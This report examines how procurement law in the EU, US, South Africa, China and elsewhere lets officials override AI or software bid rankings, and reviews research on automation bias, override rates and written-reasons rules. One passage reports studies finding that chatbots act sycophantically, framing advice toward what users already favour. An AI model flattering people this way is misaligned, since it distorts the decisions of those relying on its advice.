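On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act that would replace this directive and two related ones. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state. According to National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act*, the EU institutions aim to finish negotiating by the end of 2027. That may be optimistic, because Legal 500's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) lists the European Parliament's lead negotiator as not yet appointed. The 2014 directive governs tenders in the meantime.

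Under the proposal, quality would normally count for at least 30 per cent of the score, and at least 50 per cent in labour-intensive contracts. The hospital tender, with half its points on quality and maintenance, would meet both minimums. National Law Review describes the minimum as "comply or explain", so an authority could give quality less weight if it justified doing so. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* says buyers could still award on price alone where the specification or contract terms secure quality.

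The European Commission says the proposal would give buyers more discretion to choose the quality criteria that best suit each tender. They would make that choice beforehand, and it would not let anyone set a ranking aside afterwards. The proposal would affect overrides indirectly, because if quality carries more points, more of the ranking depends on marks that need judgement. Language models gave those marks least consistently in the Ohio tests, so officials would have more to correct.

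The proposal would require buyers to consider security risks, such as cyber-attacks, espionage and overreliance on suppliers from outside the EU, from planning to the end of the contract. It would let them exclude bidders if such risks materialise. Cyprus Mail's *EU proposes simpler public tender rules, 'Buy European' criteria* (2026) reports that authorities could also rule out bids with less than 50 per cent European content, subject to the EU's trade agreements. An official worried about who makes A's control units might then have a rule to rely on.

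The proposal would also bring more software into the early stages. Buyers could run automated eligibility checks through a new EU-wide marketplace, and the anti-fraud measures would include Arachne+, a data-mining tool that gives risk scores. In its account, the Commission does not explain what a buyer should do if she believes an eligibility result or risk score is wrong.

### The same ranking in the United States, South Africa and China

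In US federal procurement, a ranking by score would be closer to advice than to a binding result. Under the tradeoff process in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an agency may pay more for a better proposal, or choose a cheaper proposal over the one with the highest technical rating. The solicitation must state the evaluation factors and their relative importance, but the agency need not use a formula to pick the winner. The long-standing text lets the source selection authority, the official who makes the decision, use other people's reports and analyses, but the decision must represent that official's "independent judgment". The government began rewriting the whole regulation in 2025, and agencies have worked from interim texts since.

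The official could therefore conclude that B's faster repairs are worth an extra $200,000 to a hospital, even though A has the higher total score. The Government Accountability Office, which hears many federal bid protests, has long treated ratings as guides to the decision. It will uphold a source selection authority who disagrees with the evaluators if the disagreement is reasonable, documented and based only on factors stated in the solicitation. However, she can't trade price against quality if the agency chose to buy from the lowest-priced firm whose proposal is technically acceptable.

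South Africa's Preferential Procurement Policy Framework Act of 2000 gives most of the points to price and the rest to specific goals, such as contracting with people whom apartheid disadvantaged. The contract must go to the firm with the most points unless objective criteria, additional to the scored ones, justify another choice. Regulations of 2022 require an authority that intends to use such criteria to state them in the tender documents. The official could pass over A because of its spare parts if the city had warned bidders that it might consider their availability. Without that warning, her legal position would be roughly the same as her European colleague's. Parliament passed a new Public Procurement Act in 2024 to replace the older statute and left the president to set the starting date.

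China gives purchasers the least discretion, at least for one large class of projects. Article 55 of the implementing regulations for its Tendering and Bidding Law covers projects that must by law go to tender and are controlled or dominated by state funds. The evaluation panel ranks up to three candidates, and the purchaser must choose the first. The purchaser may choose the next candidate or hold a new tender if the first withdraws, can't perform because of events beyond its control, fails to provide the required performance guarantee, or is found to have broken the law in a way that affects the result.

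| System | What first place leads to | When the second bid can win |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The award, if the bid complies and the bidder is eligible | After a correction to the marks, or a lawful rejection of the first bid |
| US federal tradeoff | A comparison by the source selection authority | When its advantages on the stated factors justify the choice |
| South Africa, 2000 Act | The award | When additional objective criteria, stated in the tender documents, justify it |
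| China, Article 55 projects | The award | When the first candidate withdraws, can't perform, gives no guarantee or has broken the law |

The stage at which someone can disagree with a software ranking depends on these rules. In the United States, an official who receives the ranking at the end of the process can still decide for herself which proposal is better. In China, Article 55 leaves the purchaser almost nothing to decide once the panel has signed its report, so only the panel's experts can keep a software ranking from becoming the award. Policy began to shift slightly in 2024, when the State Council's General Office called for purchasers to check panel reports and have the panel correct any errors. But an expert in Zhejiang who differs widely from the AI can expect a review of the case afterwards, which puts pressure on experts at the one stage where disagreement still has an effect.

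### Rules that require a person in the decision

Procurement law of this kind limits what an official may decide. A few newer rules deal with the opposite danger, that nobody decides anything.

The most direct provision is Article 30 of Italy's 2023 procurement code, which requires authorities to automate their activities where possible, including with AI. A person must contribute to the decision and be able to check, validate or refute the automated result. Each bidder has a right to know that an automated process concerns it and to receive meaningful information about its logic. Authorities that buy or develop such systems must secure access to the source code and the documentation needed to understand how they work.

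Italian judges had developed these principles earlier, in cases about an algorithm that assigned schoolteachers to provinces far from home. The code extends them to companies that bid for contracts. The word "capable" weakens the requirement, because a panel member who could refute a score but approves forty in ten minutes has arguably satisfied the text. Article 30 lets officials refute a score in order to apply the criteria properly, so it does not entitle them to choose the second-ranked bid merely because they prefer it.

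Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. These requirements apply to bid evaluation systems only if they count as high-risk, and published advice conflicts on whether they do. Osborne Clarke's *Regulated public procurement* states that the Act classifies public procurement as a high-risk use. *Where does the proposed EU AI Act place procurement*, a post on the procurement lawyer Albert Sanchez-Graells's website, found no procurement uses in Annex III's closed list of high-risk systems. The closest entry was for systems that decide whether individuals can receive public benefits.

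That post dealt with the draft, but the final Annex III doesn't list procurement either. It names eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. Osborne Clarke may have meant the model contract clauses mentioned in the same passage, but those are for authorities buying AI systems, not using AI to choose suppliers. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas. A lawyer might argue, for example, that a tool that scores the CVs of engineers named in a bid falls under the entry for evaluating job candidates. Ordinary software for ranking bids seems to fall outside the list, so EU law does not require its makers to build in the override that Article 14 describes.

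Data protection law helps only some bidders. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, including where a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. For years, organisations could reply that a person signed off every decision. The Court of Justice weakened that argument in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

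The reasoning in *SCHUFA* fits a procurement ranking rather well. If officials nearly always award the contract to the firm that the software ranked first, the software is arguably making the decision, even though an official signs it. The court did not ask whether the scores were accurate, so an authority could not defend itself simply by showing that its software is usually right. But *SCHUFA* is a consumer credit case, and the GDPR protects living people, while most bidders are companies. A self-employed translator who bids for court work could rely on Article 22, but the lift manufacturers could not. An engineer whose CV lowers her employer's score by a few points would struggle to show that the decision was about her.

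### Fettering and delegation

Where no special rule on automation applies, general administrative law may still require a person to make the decision. In UK law, a body to which Parliament has given a discretion must not fetter it, meaning it must not follow a fixed rule so rigidly that it stops considering the case in front of it. The body must also not delegate the discretion unless the law allows this, expressly or by implication.

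Two cases from 1970 limit how far an official may rely on a fixed policy or another official's view. In *British Oxygen*, a ministry that gave grants for industrial equipment refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. A company that had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders, at about £20 each, objected. The House of Lords allowed the policy as long as the ministry was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. In *Lavender*, the planning minister refused permission for a gravel pit because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

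An official who never opens the bids and awards every contract to the firm that a vendor's model ranks first seems much like the planning minister. Zerilli et al. conclude that unthinking reliance on algorithmic tools in the public sector "probably amounts to a breach" of these principles. Their caution is reasonable, because they studied policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in six other countries but no cases from bid evaluation, and automation bias had not become a major concern in procedural fairness law in any of the six. A losing bidder would also have to prove that the official followed the ranking without thinking, which is hard when the signature and the report look the same whether or not the official thought about the decision.

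The principles apply less widely in procurement than in those fields. An authority has no discretion to fetter when it awards price points by its published formula. The risk arises when it marks quality, assesses a bidder's reply to a query about a low price, or decides whether to exclude a bidder or cancel the procurement, because the law expects someone to use judgement in those decisions.

This also helps with a difficulty in the checklist from Zerilli et al., which recommends that authorities "effectively" bar people from interfering with a machine's output on subtasks that machines do better, since a person who meddles with a superior system can make its results worse. That makes sense for arithmetic, but for a quality mark it could bring about the delegation that the same guide warns against, even if the machine's marks were better on average. However accurate the tool is, an authority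 needs a law that permits it to hand over the legal power to decide.

Practising lawyers mostly give cautious advice on this point. Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a Nutshell*, on the UK's Procurement Act 2023, says that AI can support qualified evaluators but not replace their critical judgements. Beriro, in *AI and procurement*, advises UK authorities not to automate evaluation without legal support and strong in-house AI expertise, because they must be able to explain each score. The K&L Gates note recommends that records show that AI outputs "informed, but did not determine, the outcome", and suggests that councils use the tender terms to reserve a right to disregard those outputs. Such a clause is easy to add and probably wise, but it would not have helped the planning minister, who was always free to disregard his colleague's objection but had a policy of following it.

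## Do officials follow recommendations they ought to reject?

An official who may lawfully disregard a ranking still has to notice that it is wrong. No published experiment appears to have tested how often bid evaluators follow faulty software advice. The closest evidence from bid evaluation concerns how a bid's price can influence the marks evaluators give. Studies of automated advice in other public decisions and in the laboratory show that people reject good advice as well as follow bad advice.

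### What a visible price does to quality marks

*Will Procurement Officials be Biased to Disregard Procurement Rules* (Dekel and Dotan, 2017) starts from a 2014 experiment by Dekel and Schurr, which found that price affects the marks evaluators give for quality. It should not, because price earns its own points. The evaluators marked two bids to drive schoolchildren in the Israeli city of Ramat Gan, with price counting for 600 of the 1,000 points and quality for 400. One bid was for $800,000. The other was for $875,000 and was stronger on most of the quality criteria. The evaluators marked both bids twice, once with the prices hidden and once with the prices in view.

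The Carrier averaged 274 points for quality when evaluators couldn't see the prices and 297 when they could, while The Transporter rose only from 358 to 367. Evaluators even scored plain facts differently. They gave The Carrier about 50 points out of 70 for its drivers' average of twelve years' experience when they didn't know the firm's price, and 57 when they did. In a second version of the test, with fewer criteria, showing the prices raised The Carrier's score by 12 points and The Transporter's by less than one.

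The Transporter came first every time, but in the first version its lead fell from 34 points to 20 once the evaluators could see the prices. A shift of that size could change the winner of a closer tender.

The price may have acted as an anchor, a number that pulls people's later estimates towards it once they have seen it. It may also have produced a halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature improves the marks for the others. Either way, experienced evaluators let the price affect a judgement that should not have depended on it, probably without meaning to.

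Dekel and Dotan then tested an earlier stage, when officials decide which bids to admit. Procurement officials looked at eight bids to supply the port of Haifa with three container cranes, at an estimated cost of $51 million. In one tender form, the cheapest bidder met the required European standard but was still waiting for the Canadian one. In another, the cheapest bidder had made cranes for 32 years but this type for only eight, and the tender required fifteen. Each form had a version with prices and a version without.

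This time the officials overcame the bias. Dekel and Dotan tentatively attribute this to the type of decision, which seems reasonable. Whether a bidder has fifteen years' experience is a factual question, but deciding if twelve years of driving deserves 50 points or 57 takes judgement.

Neither experiment tested advice from software. If the pattern carries over, a wrong mark for quality would sway a panel more than a wrong flag that a bid is inadmissible. That would be unfortunate, because language models marked quality least consistently in the Ohio tests. But the comparison is loose. A suggested mark might sway evaluators more than a price does, because it is presented as the right answer. They might also give it less weight, because they know that software makes mistakes.

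### Trials of AI in procurement measure other things

Recent experiments with AI in procurement are related to this question but do not answer it. J-PAL's *Scaling AI in Public Procurement to Enhance Competition and Performance* describes a planned randomised trial with Chile's public procurement office. Its listed outcomes include how many firms bid, what prices they offer and how small firms fare, but not whether officials accept the AI's advice. In the three experiments in *Brave new procurement deals*, a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer, and business students or professional negotiators played the supplier. These participants were bargaining against the software, so they had no recommendation to accept or reject.

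*Public Procurement in Age of AI*, a Latvian paper comparing AI-supported procurement with the traditional kind, claims that AI cuts the time by up to 50 per cent and makes supplier selection 25 per cent more accurate. Even if the accuracy figure is right, it measures the combined performance of officials and software. A panel that accepted every recommendation from a fairly good tool could produce the same gain as one that caught the tool's mistakes.

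### Three teachers and a score

The most relevant experiments on public decisions involve schools. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine they sat on a school board, as volunteers there sometimes do. The board had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. One group read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other that consultants had. Both read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

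The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe. In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5 per cent let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from the algorithm, compared with 11.9 per cent when it came from consultants. About four in five instead let go the teacher with the worst written assessment. A second study, with 904 people, had similar results.

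This is good evidence against the idea that people simply do what an algorithm tells them. However, the task made disagreement easy. The contradictory assessment appeared next to the score in a small table, and participants had only one decision to make and lost nothing by ignoring the score. A panel member has to find the contradiction herself, perhaps in an annex, while she has other bids to assess. The comparison with consultants also tests only whether people trust an algorithm more than a consultant, so people could trust both too much and still show no difference.

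In the second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence to advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. They gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname in some versions and a Dutch one in others. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent let her go when the name was Moroccan and 8.6 per cent when it was Dutch.

That result is weaker than its reputation suggests. It is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 for the two-sided test). Most of the difference came from people who thought that consultants had produced the score. When the score came from the algorithm, the figures were close, at 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. The study was too small to show that selective adherence differs between the two kinds of advice, but it gives little direct support for selective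 adherence to algorithms.

The third study is the most useful here because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. Only 4.8 per cent followed the algorithm's score, compared with 8.6 per cent for the consultants' score. They were also less likely to let the lowest-scoring teacher go when she had a Moroccan surname (5.0 per cent) than when she had a Dutch one (8.3 per cent), the opposite of what the members of the public did.

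The timing probably matters, because the civil servants answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants wary, though they accept that some may have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey linked to the government. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was smaller, at 6.9 against 8.8 per cent, and no longer significant. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Officials can also behave very differently at work than in a survey. In the benefits scandal, tax staff checked the algorithm's flags by hand and still treated families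 unfairly.

Court records give some evidence of selective adherence in real decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study of Kentucky by Stevenson. In 2011, the state began requiring judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. Releases went up at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were more likely to accept a low-risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one. The study compares records over time, so other differences between the cases may explain part of this pattern. In a tender, a panel might similarly accept a low mark for an unknown firm and question the same mark for the current supplier, though this is only an analogy.

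### From cockpits to chatbots

Research on automation bias began with machines that people had good reason to trust. In an early experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students used a simulated cockpit. All of them had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to announce and followed some of its wrong prompts when the gauges contradicted them. Students who had only the gauges did better on those events.

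The Dutch participants resisted, but the students in the cockpit did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this is because pilots and doctors had grown used to reliable automation, while most of their own participants had little experience of algorithms in government. If they are right, officials could defer more to a good system the longer it performs well. A panel that corrects the software carefully during a three-month trial may have stopped checking it by the third year.

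Unlike a warning light, an LLM gives advice in fluent sentences, often with reasons. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an LLM's help, giving 736 pairs of answers. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the LLM's answer 64 per cent of the time when it was right. When the LLM was wrong, physicians who had been right resisted its advice 65 per cent of the time, so bad advice overturned about a third of these correct answers. The 65 per cent figure is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 51 to 78 per cent), but even at the top of that range, physicians would have given up a correct answer in about a fifth of these cases.

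Advice can also influence people who follow it only part of the way. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each participant then received either an aggressive or a conservative fixed AI recommendation and could revise their choices. Eighty-one per cent made changes, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, by about half the suggested adjustment. On average, 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios.

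The same proportion could change who wins a tender. Suppose the software misses the night-shift rota in a lift company's bid and gives its maintenance plan four out of ten instead of seven. If 37 per cent of that three-mark error reached the panel's own mark, the company would lose 1.1 marks. With maintenance worth 20 points, that is 2.2 points, enough to erase a two-point lead. The real figure could be much lower or higher, because pension savers choosing among acceptable investments face a different task from engineers checking a maintenance plan against evidence.

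*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) tested a task a little closer to public administration. Its 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, saw numerical advice and then made a final forecast. When the advice came from two AI sources, one presented as their organisation's and the other as their own personal AI, they gave their first forecast only about a third of the weight in their final one. An official who privately asks a chatbot for a second opinion on the software's recommendation might therefore give her own judgement less weight.

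Asking officials whether they trust the software won't reveal how much they follow it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions.

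The participants also rated the chatbot as more sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Such a chatbot could simply agree with a panel member who already had a favourite. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, and recorded which way each person leaned before the conversation. The model framed its advice in favour of that initial leaning, but an ordinary chat with it still made choices less polarised on average, so sycophantic advice did not automatically harm decisions.

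### Why people follow in one setting and refuse in another

The effort needed to disagree seems to matter a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Officials would face much the same conditions if a scoring form let them accept the software's mark with one click but made them go through three more screens to change it.

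Workload has a similar effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes earlier research reporting that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their minds are already busy. Time pressure probably adds to this. An authority that buys software to speed up evaluation and then shortens the evaluation meeting to match leaves the panel less time to find mistakes.

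After seeing software fail, people tend to rely on it too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015, in laboratory experiments where people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms are a common cause. In procurement, warnings about abnormally low bids seem the most likely to have this effect. An official who has asked ten flagged firms for an explanation and received ten good ones may not examine the eleventh closely enough.

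Alon-Barkat and Busuioc mention work by Logg, Minson and Moore on "algorithm appreciation", which found people relying too heavily on algorithmic advice, so aversion is not the general rule either. The two findings are compatible if people start out fairly trusting of an algorithm and then lose trust in it over errors that they would forgive in a colleague.

Evidence on written reasons is mixed. Choi and colleagues gave some of their pension savers a short rationale with the recommendation, but the rationale had no detectable effect on how far they followed the recommendation. Physicians adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time when they judged that at least one cited source supported the LLM's answer, compared with 34 per cent when they did not. They resisted wrong advice 35 per cent of the time when they saw such support, compared with 92 per cent when they did not. However, physicians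 who already believed an answer may have been more likely to judge a source supportive, so the citations may not have caused these differences.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may explain part of the disagreement. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out alone. In bid evaluation, a quotation beside each mark makes it easy to catch invented content, but not to spot an annex the AI overlooked. If evaluators respond as the physicians did, a wrong mark supported by a genuine quotation could be more dangerous than one with no support.

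Expertise helps people reject bad recommendations, though perhaps less than procurement panels believe. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task that resembled their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey attributes much of the difference to incentives, since people who are paid by the task have little reason to check the recommendations.

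In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point were also less prone to automation bias than members of the US public. The cadets knew more about AI, with an average score of 0.53 on a knowledge index, compared with 0.27 for the public. But the difference in automation bias remained after the study adjusted for people's background in AI and their beliefs about it, so knowledge may not be the reason.

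The physicians were experts answering questions in their own field, yet they gave up a third of their correct answers when the LLM contradicted them. An experienced lift engineer is probably still less likely than a randomly chosen official to follow a bad recommendation, particularly on a criterion she knows well. But when panel members come from a general pool, as in China, a river engineer may receive a recommendation about a reservoir, and her expertise protects her less.

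### How to read an override rate

A few administrations outside procurement have figures for how often staff change a computer's result. From 2014, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in less than 1 per cent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. In Catalonia, prison staff reportedly departed from RisCanvi, which estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, in about 3 per cent of cases.

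The nearest figure from bid evaluation is the 91.17 per cent rate of "unanimous expert adoption" in Hefei. The remainder isn't quite an override rate, because it may include cases in which only one expert objected, and the figure covers findings from AI monitoring as well as marks.

Low rates like these look like deference, and they may be. But the rate depends on three things at once. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that people change, and s the share of right outputs that people change, then

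override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × s

Three unknown numbers can't be calculated from one observed number. The table shows three hypothetical panels that each received 1,000 marks from software. It assumes that changing a wrong mark always corrects it.

| Panel | Wrong marks from the software | Wrong marks corrected | Right marks spoiled | Override rate | Wrong marks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
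| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 10 | 3% | 190 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 190 | 20% | 210 |

Panels A and B override recommendations at the same rate, but A catches every mistake while B misses nine out of ten. Panel C looks the most independent but does the most damage, because it changes far more marks from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

An authority can learn more from its override rate if it knows how accurate its software is. If independent checks show that the software gets 20 per cent of marks wrong, an override rate of 3 per cent means that the panel accepted at least 17 wrong marks in every hundred. An override rate of 20 per cent, however, would not show that the panel had changed the right marks.

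*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes good reliance as both following advice when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong. The physician study had an answer key, so it could report these separately. It also recorded each physician's initial answer before showing the advice, so it could identify cases in which a physician had changed a correct answer. Neither analysis is possible with a tender file that contains only the software's mark and the final mark.

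Officials can also be right to follow the software. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection, gave some workers access to an algorithm's assessment of families. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent when workers had this support. The study suggests that the workers were not simply obeying the tool, which helped partly by drawing attention to new information and prompting fuller discussion. The trial did not test whether changing a software ranking leads to better contracts.

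Even a perfect count of overrides would miss the partial influence seen among the pension savers. Suppose a panel member would have given the lift company seven for maintenance, but sees the software's four and gives six. The file records an override, which a reviewer might take as a sign of independent judgement, but the company has still lost a mark because the software never read an annex.

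## What do rules on written reasons require, and how do they affect overrides?

A documented-justification rule requires an official to give written reasons for a decision, or for departing from a recommendation, so the tender file contains more information about any override. Some of these rules require reasons for every award, whether or not the official agreed with the advice she received. Others require them only when she departs from the advice, which makes agreeing the easier choice. Nearly all of these rules refer to decisions or to the advice of panels and committees, not to software output.

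### Reasons for every award

In US federal procurement, *15.308 Source selection decision* requires the source selection authority to document the decision and the rationale for any tradeoffs, including what the government gains for any extra cost. The authority doesn't have to quantify the tradeoffs. For example, an authority who pays $200,000 more for a lift company that repairs breakdowns faster must explain why the faster repairs justify the higher price, but doesn't have to calculate their value.

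This is the long-standing text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the government is rewriting. Edwards's side-by-side contents in *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* show that the rule moves to section 15.205. A marked-up comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows that the official must still exercise independent judgement, compare the proposals against all the criteria and document her rationale. However, the new version appears to drop the sentence that let her use reports and analyses prepared by others. That probably changes little, because the new section doesn't forbid such reports and one aim of the overhaul was to remove wording that no statute required. But an agency defending its use of an AI report could no longer cite an express permission to rely on others' analysis.

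Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, told staff at the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to follow the new text starting on 3 November 2025. But the codified text remains until the government completes a formal rulemaking. Sacilotto, Howard and Sizemore, in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, counted four proposed rules out of a planned twelve. Neither version of the section mentions software.

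The official also has to consider who will read her reasons. The Army's supplement, *5115.308 Source selection decision*, requires a single summary document of her reasoning that the Army can release to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Under the overhauled rules, a losing bidder that asks for a debriefing learns about its significant weaknesses, the rationale for the award and, if the agency developed one, the overall ranking. It is unclear whether a ranking produced only by the software would count. For defence contracts above $100 million, the agency must disclose a redacted copy of the decision document itself.

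This duty applies whether an official agrees or disagrees with the evaluators, but disagreeing takes more work. An official who accepts the evaluators' findings can draw on their report, while one who rejects a finding has to write her own reasons, which GAO may review. In one case on Wifcon, a website that compiles protest decisions, the evaluators recorded a weakness because a firm called NetImpact might not supply enough staff. The source selection authority removed the weakness, and GAO could not conclude from the record that this was reasonable.

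Article 84 of the EU's 2014 directive also requires the authority to write a report on every contract the directive covers, naming the winner and explaining why it won. The authority must also keep, for at least three years, enough documentation to justify its decisions at every stage, including records of internal deliberations. That wording is broad enough to cover a decision to change a mark given by software, although the article doesn't mention such decisions.

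The directive requires more written justification from an official who follows a price flag than from one who overrides it. The report must include the reasons for rejecting a bid as abnormally low, but the article doesn't require it to include reasons for accepting a bid that the software flagged. An official who dismisses a flag should still keep a note under the general duty to document decisions.

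### How much explanation is enough?

English courts have considered this question for years, mostly in disputes about moderation, the meeting at which evaluators compare their separate marks and agree on one. *Reasons and Reasoning*, by Wisdom, Parkin and Nail, traces the cases under the 2015 regulations that put the EU directive into UK law. In *Lancashire*, the court criticised notes that didn't explain how panel members had resolved their differences. In *Bechtel*, the court said that authorities need not keep a verbatim record and treated the evaluators' separate draft marks as steps towards the final one. In *Braceurself*, the court found that notes capturing the essence of the discussion were sufficient. However, the reasons for the final mark must be complete.

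These cases don't settle how a court would treat a mark suggested by software. A panel might call that mark a draft and keep only a brief note of why it changed a four to a seven. But the court in *Bechtel* also approved guidance that recommends a full audit trail of score changes, with reasons. The cautious course would be to record the software's mark and explain the change at the time, especially because judges examine an explanation more closely the later it appears.

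Wisdom and colleagues point out that detailed records can protect an authority from the accusation that it invented its reasons afterwards, but can also give a rival bidder clear evidence of a mistake. In *EnergySolutions*, the judge noted that the authority seemed to have considered limiting its records because a court could order it to disclose them. A rule requiring written reasons may therefore lead officials to write less about their doubts or leave them out.

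A judgment of August 2026 concerned the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which reversed a score its evaluators had agreed. The department wanted a video-calling service that ran inside government web pages. Involve, a bidder, proposed pages on its own system that would display a government web address. Two evaluators gave its answer seven out of ten, and the third gave it one because he thought the proposal didn't meet the specification. They agreed on seven, but he remained unhappy, and the department reopened the question for all bidders. A new evaluator replaced one who had gone on maternity leave. The panel then agreed on one, which excluded Involve before the department had evaluated its price.

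In *Involve v DWP*, the judge, O'Farrell (2026), held that the department could reopen the scores to check that it had applied the criteria correctly. She thought Involve could fairly complain that the department had kept a poor record of its reasons, and said a complete audit trail would have been prudent. But the gaps didn't make the decision to reopen unlawful. She found a separate breach at the second meeting because the dissenting evaluator had compared only Involve's proposal with an existing service, and that comparison was not one of the criteria.

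That tender involved no software recommendation, but the same reasoning would help an official who has a good reason for overriding a software mark and keeps few written records. Her override could survive a challenge if witnesses can explain what the records leave out. It would be more vulnerable if full records showed that she had used a test outside the criteria.

The UK's Procurement Act 2023, which has governed most new tenders since February 2025, changes the wording of the rules. Before an authority publishes its award notice, it must send every bidder whose tender it assessed a summary that explains the scores. It must also keep the records it considers sufficient to explain material decisions. It is uncertain how far the older cases apply to these duties. Under either set of rules, a bidder can receive a good explanation of its final score without learning that software first suggested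 a different one.

### Reasons only for disagreeing

In South Africa, section 114 of the Municipal Finance Management Act of 2003 requires written reasons only when a municipality approves a tender other than the one recommended in the normal course of its supply chain policy. The accounting officer, usually the municipal manager, must send the reasons to the Auditor-General, the National Treasury and the provincial treasury. Regulations made in 2005 set a deadline of ten working days.

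The section doesn't mention software, so its effect depends on where in the process the software is used. Suppose the software ranks lift company A first, but the evaluation committee reads the annexes and recommends B. If the municipality approves B, nobody has to write to the treasuries, even though the committee has overruled the software. If the committee instead adopts the software's ranking and a later decision-maker chooses B, the municipality must report the departure. The rule therefore gives a software ranking extra protection once a committee has adopted it, whether or not the committee checked it.

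Section 114 makes an exception when the municipality approves a different tender to rectify an irregularity. An official who found that the committee had overlooked B's night-shift rota might try to rely on this exception. But it is arguable whether an overlooked annex counts as an irregularity, so a careful accounting officer would probably send the letter anyway.

The Philippines had a similar rule under its 2003 procurement law, which a new law replaced in 2024. A bids and awards committee recommended an award, and the head of the procuring entity approved or disapproved it. Under the implementing rules, the head could disapprove it only on valid, reasonable and justifiable grounds, given in writing. The rule applied to the committee's recommendation, so it would have covered a software recommendation only if the committee's report included it.

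Courts offer a closer parallel to software recommendations. New Jersey's bail law, in force since 2017, requires judges to consider a risk assessment, which draws on a computed score, before deciding how to release a defendant. A judge whose order goes against the assessment's recommendation must explain why in the order.

| Rule | When the official owes reasons | Who receives them | Does the text cover software advice? |
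|---|---|---|---|
| US acquisition regulation | Every source selection decision | The contract file; losing bidders receive a summary on request | Not expressly |
| EU directive, Article 84 | Every contract it covers | The file; the Commission or national authorities on request | Not expressly |
| UK Procurement Act 2023 | Every assessed tender | The bidder concerned | Not expressly |
| South Africa, section 114 | Approval of a tender that was not the recommended one | The Auditor-General and the treasuries | Only through a formal recommendation |
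| Philippines, rules under the 2003 law | Disapproval of the recommended award | The committee | Only through the committee |
| New Jersey bail law | An order that goes against the risk assessment | Readers of the order | Yes |

Requiring written reasons only for overrides has a sensible purpose. An official who passes over the recommended firm may be doing a friend a favour, and auditors can't check every award, so they can use reports on overrides to decide where to look. But an official who follows a bad recommendation, honestly or corruptly, files no such report.

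An authority can also make disagreement burdensome without requiring reasons for it. Zhejiang reviews experts who differ widely from its AI, so an expert may expect to have to explain a disagreement later, even if she doesn't have to give reasons on a form beforehand.

### How a one-sided duty can change the decision

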